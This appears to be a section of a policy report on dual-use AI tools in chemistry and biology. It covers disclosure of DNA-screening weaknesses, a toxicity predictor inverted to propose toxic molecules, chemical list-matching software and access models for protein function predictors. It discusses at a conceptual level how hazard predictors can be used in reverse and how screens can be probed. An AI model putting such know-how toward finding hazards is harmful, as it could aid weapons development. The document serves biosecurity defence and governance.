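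*Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how computer security researchers keep a flaw quiet for perhaps 90 days and then publish it in full, with enough detail to teach others how to find similar ones. The post lists this among the practices that would be bad for biosecurity. The Paraphrase team followed computer security practice in reporting the flaw privately and repairing it before publication, but did not adopt the deadline. Its paper appeared in *Science* about 23 months after its first report, and the team still withholds some of the material.

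Leaving it out did little harm here, because the tool makers were co-authors and had good reason to hurry. Someone who reported a flaw and was ignored would need another way to apply pressure, such as reporting it to a regulator. Twist also started with a standard framework for assessing software flaws, which Diggans said was a helpful foundation but did not fully capture the risks of computational biology tools.

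Unlike many software patches, the repair is incomplete. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says he expects a continuing need to find and fix new weaknesses, including some outside protein design. Diggans would like the study repeated every six months, since the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper appeared. IBBIS wants AI developers to be able to warn screening companies about a new design method before publishing it, which would give the companies a head start without anyone having to discover the weakness by accident.

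The 2026 follow-up used the IBBIS scheme again, though it came from largely the same team. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was discussing a similar arrangement with other groups that had hazardous data. The follow-up does not report how many people have applied for the original material, how many IBBIS refused or how long they waited. Those figures would show whether the scheme serves outside researchers well. Others are extending the idea from data to design tools. Carter's 2026 paper for NTI, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes ways to manage who can use them.

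Cost may limit how widely this approach spreads. Microsoft could afford an endowment, but a university laboratory that finds the next weakness probably could not. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that tiered access would be expensive, that academics and small companies do not have the money, and that governments would need to help pay for it.

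## Hazard predictors in chemistry and biology that can be used in reverse

The DNA screening software that Wittmann and colleagues tested looks for resemblance to known hazards. Software that could predict what an unfamiliar molecule does would catch more, but it would also let someone who has nothing harmful yet score many candidates and keep those rated most dangerous. This differs from probing a screen, which is done by someone who already has something harmful and wants to learn whether the screen will miss it. Someone searching for a hazard doesn't need to get anything past the screen, so the risk exists even if no company ever runs the software.

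Improving a screen usually makes probing it less rewarding, but improving a hazard predictor makes it more useful in reverse. Suppose a toxicity predictor screens ten million molecules, ten of them dangerous, and catches nine of the ten. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100,000 harmless molecules. Cutting the rate to 0.01 per cent reduces that to about 1,000, so a drug company discards far fewer good candidates, but anyone looking for the dangerous molecules has a list about a hundredth as long to search.

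### An experiment in drug design

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases, had built a toxicity predictor to steer its drug-design software away from dangerous molecules. Its scientists had never thought about misuse until the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited them to speak about it at a conference. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues used the predictor to steer the software toward toxic molecules instead. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules within hours, none of which the team made.

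The toxicity of the new molecules was therefore only a prediction, and Urbina told Chemistry World that some would be false positives. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, concludes that the study showed how easily people can redirect such a tool but did not show that any particular new molecule is toxic. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was surprised mainly by how much the result shocked drug researchers. He thought developers should naturally run this kind of test on their own software.

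Urbina and colleagues published their account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. In the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission. The authors had already censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more.

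In the Paraphrase Project, by contrast, reviewers asked for more of the sensitive detail. Both decisions are reasonable. Makers of DNA screening software needed to reproduce the weakness to repair it, but Urbina and colleagues had found no flaw that anyone could repair, because they had simply run their predictor in reverse. The idea may have been the most useful part for a malicious reader, and the paper could hardly warn anyone without stating it.

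Ekins says that publishing the 2022 paper got more people to discuss misuse, but he also asks whether it should have been published. He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work, and planning at that stage how to share the results, if at all. Even a careful plan can fail, as when the journal accidentally released the 2022 paper before telling its authors.

### Access to a toxicity predictor

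The team's main recommendation on access was to offer models through a public API and provide the code and data only on request. The team also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules without a medical purpose. Ekins later suggested a waiting list, like the one OpenAI first used for its language model GPT-3, and methods of training a model on encrypted data without decrypting it. Urbina strongly supports sharing scientific data, and told Chemistry World that new US guidelines encouraging it did not mention misuse.

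An API lets the operator see how people use the predictor, but the operator can infer little about intent from the number of queries because drug companies routinely check huge numbers of molecules. These companies may also be unwilling to send confidential designs to someone else's server. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, suggests more specific warning signs for chemical design services, such as repeated requests about highly toxic structures without a legitimate purpose.

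The operator can also limit what the predictor returns. A drug developer often needs to know only that a molecule is too toxic to pursue, but someone searching for a weapon wants to know which molecules are most toxic. A hosted service could return the same result for every molecule above a set toxicity level without inconveniencing most honest users much. If the developer publishes the weights, users can see the full score.

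### Synthesis and precursors

Jeffrey Kovac, a University of Tennessee chemist who writes about scientific ethics, doubted that AI had changed much. He told Chemistry World that good chemists have long designed new molecules, and that existing chemical weapons are so toxic that a more toxic one might make no real difference. Urbina himself called synthesis "another barrier" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours*.

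Controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon, may matter even more. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) observes that there have been no publicly documented amateur attempts to make nerve agents in more than two decades. He attributes this to scarce and closely policed precursors, not to a lack of chemical knowledge. If he is right, a long list of candidate molecules is of little use to an amateur.

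These barriers could weaken. Jogalekar himself argues that AI is making such attempts somewhat more likely to succeed. Urbina and colleagues warned that many companies make molecules to order with few if any checks, so orders for custom molecules may lack the protection that screening gives DNA orders. The OPCW advisers add that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss some activity when customers can have experiments done in remote, automated laboratories.

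Precursor controls work best against amateurs. A government weapons programme can obtain chemicals and probably employs people who could design a molecule without the predictor. The predictor would matter most to a group with a laboratory and competent chemists but no idea which new molecule to make. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". There may be few such groups today, but a published predictor will still be available if synthesis becomes easier.

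### Matching chemicals to a list

A screen that recognises only listed substances carries much less of this risk, because the lists are already public. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of controlled chemicals. Export-control bodies such as the Australia Group, whose 42 members coordinate their national rules, also publish lists.

A customs officer may have only minutes to check a shipment against these lists. The same chemical can have many names, and slightly different forms of it have different registry numbers. Some entries cover a family of chemicals, defined by a shared core structure and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. If a core has three positions and each can take any of ten groups, one entry covers 1,000 chemicals, most of which may never have been made.

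Stefano Costanzi's research group at American University and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, built a prototype that does this check. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes how it works.

1. The user enters a name, registry number or structural code, or draws the molecule.
2. The software converts this into a diagram of the molecule's structure in a standard form.
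3. It compares the structure with the individual chemicals and families on eight control lists.
4. It reports any entry that matches.

The OPCW's own database lists the known members of each family. Costanzi's prototype stores the definition of each family, so it can also recognise members that no one has made yet. It therefore generalises a little, but only to chemicals that the published definitions already cover.

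The intended users include customs and border officers, police, first responders, and staff of chemical and shipping companies. The prototype was not ready for front-line officers. It ran on commercial desktop software and could not read customs forms or check several chemicals at once, and testers sometimes had to look up a chemical elsewhere first. Companies can also buy similar software. Certara's *Compliance Checker* (2025) describes one such product, which covers narcotics as well as chemical weapons.

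The Stimson Center wants to develop a cheap web-based version. Its *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) reports that participants at its 2024 workshops, who included customs and trade-control representatives from 13 countries, also asked for tools that work offline. An offline tool means giving copies to many offices, which would be a serious drawback for a toxicity predictor but matters little for this tool.

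Publishing the tool would reveal little because the control lists are public. *Lists of chemical warfare agents and precursors from international nonproliferation frameworks* describes the annotated versions that Costanzi's group has already put on its website, with structures that anyone can download. A smuggler could use the tool to confirm that a chemical is unlisted, but a trained chemist could work that out from the lists. The tool is also a poor guide to danger, since it would return "no match" for both table sugar and an unlisted poison.

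The main weakness of screening against the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules is that it can miss weapons that aren't listed. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* argues that the schedules are too rigid for new kinds of substance, and gives the example of the Novichok nerve agents, which chemists designed to avoid matching listed compounds. Under the convention, an unlisted poison can still be an illegal weapon depending on what someone intends to do with it, but software that compares structures cannot judge intent.

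### Predicting what a protein does

Screens for DNA orders can miss redesigned toxins for a similar reason. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes adding screens that predict whether the protein an order encodes could have a hazardous function. Its 21 co-authors include Horvitz, Wittmann, Alexanian and Diggans from the Paraphrase Project, as well as scientists from NIST and SecureDNA.

They argue that such predictions are possible because working proteins are rare. Even for a simple function such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one possible sequence in 100 billion may work. A protein has to fold into a stable form and have the right parts in the right places, and these requirements create patterns that a model can learn.

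A screen could start with a small model that predicts only whether a sequence might encode one type of toxin, rather than everything the protein does. Developers would train it on known and computer-generated examples of that type and on a wide range of harmless sequences. The model would classify each order as clear, likely hazardous, or too uncertain to rule out a hazard, and an expert would review orders in the last two groups.

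Using many specialist models together would produce too many false alarms, as happens when an aggregator queries many detectors at once. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes this problem and predicts that developers will gradually move towards broader models. Broader models would also be more useful to someone searching for an unfamiliar hazard.

A good function predictor would also help defenders judge which redesigned toxins are likely to work, so they could concentrate on the most dangerous variants, but it would help an adversary in the same way.

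### Who would get the function predictors

*Beyond sequence similarity* treats both the training data and the finished models as sensitive. It recommends starting with well-known toxins, where most of what an adversary could learn is already in the scientific literature, and using harmless substitutes where possible. For less familiar hazards, it proposes three levels of access. Model developers would work with the data under secure conditions, trusted DNA companies and makers of screening tools would receive the weights, and everyone else would submit sequences to a hosted service. It recommends setting up this system early, while the models are still fairly safe.

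According to the proposal, this would contain the information hazard, because a company could run a toxin model without seeing the variants used to train it. That protects the training data better than the knowledge in the model. A company that holds the weights can score as many sequences as it likes, and so can anyone who steals the weights. The risk of theft grows with the number of companies that hold a copy.

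Another prediction in the proposal is that frequent retraining would make the screens hard to evade. This would help against probing, since an adversary who had studied last year's version could not be sure what the current one would miss. But retraining would not help against reverse use, because a stolen copy of last year's model would be just as useful for finding hazardous proteins after every company had replaced it.

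A hosted service avoids distributing the weights, but its operator has to see the orders. SecureDNA can compare disguised pieces of DNA because it looks for exact matches, whereas a function predictor would normally need the undisguised sequence. Some manufacturers may refuse to send customers' trade secrets to an outside service. Carter would match access to each biological AI tool's risk, and regards a supervised API as a way to reach more users without giving them the tool. Such an API would suit a small laboratory better than a manufacturer with confidential orders.

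Another approach is to screen the purpose of a design before the model produces it. NTI's *Risky Business* describes an early version for tools that design proteins to bind to a chosen target. The screen checks the target against a database of potentially harmful targets, so it can stop a request without predicting what an entirely new protein would do. It needs a good database, which could be an information hazard. Anyone who runs an open design tool can also skip the check. NTI suggests combining the screen with access for trusted users.

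### When a better screen is riskier to publish

The table compares what different screens can recognise with what a copy would give someone looking for a new hazard.

| Screen | What it can recognise | What a copy offers |
|---|---|---|
| List of individual chemicals | Listed chemicals and their variants | Almost nothing beyond the public lists |
| List that includes families | New members of a listed family as well | A quicker way to apply public definitions |
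| Specialist function predictor | Unfamiliar proteins with one known harmful function | Help choosing among designs for that function |
| General hazard predictor | Hazards that nobody has listed | Help finding new hazards |

A hazard predictor that performs badly on unfamiliar molecules is of little use for either screening or misuse. Improving its accuracy makes it more useful for both, so developers can't rely on early tests that show little potential for misuse. They need to repeat the assessment before publishing each new version.

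Defenders can sometimes publish what they learn from a predictor without publishing the predictor. The OPCW advisers recommend using AI to map chemicals similar to known weapons, which may include thousands of similarly lethal ones outside current controls. Publishing a ranking of those chemicals would spare an adversary the work of identifying the most dangerous ones. Adding a whole family to a control list, as the Stimson Center has proposed for precursors, would let customs officers stop the dangerous members without revealing which ones they are. However, it would also control harmless members, and the listing would still hint that the family contains dangerous chemicals.

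This works for hazards similar enough to known ones that officials can define a family covering them. To catch a poison or protein unlike anything on the lists, a company would have to run the predictor itself, which is the kind of screen that would be most dangerous to publish.
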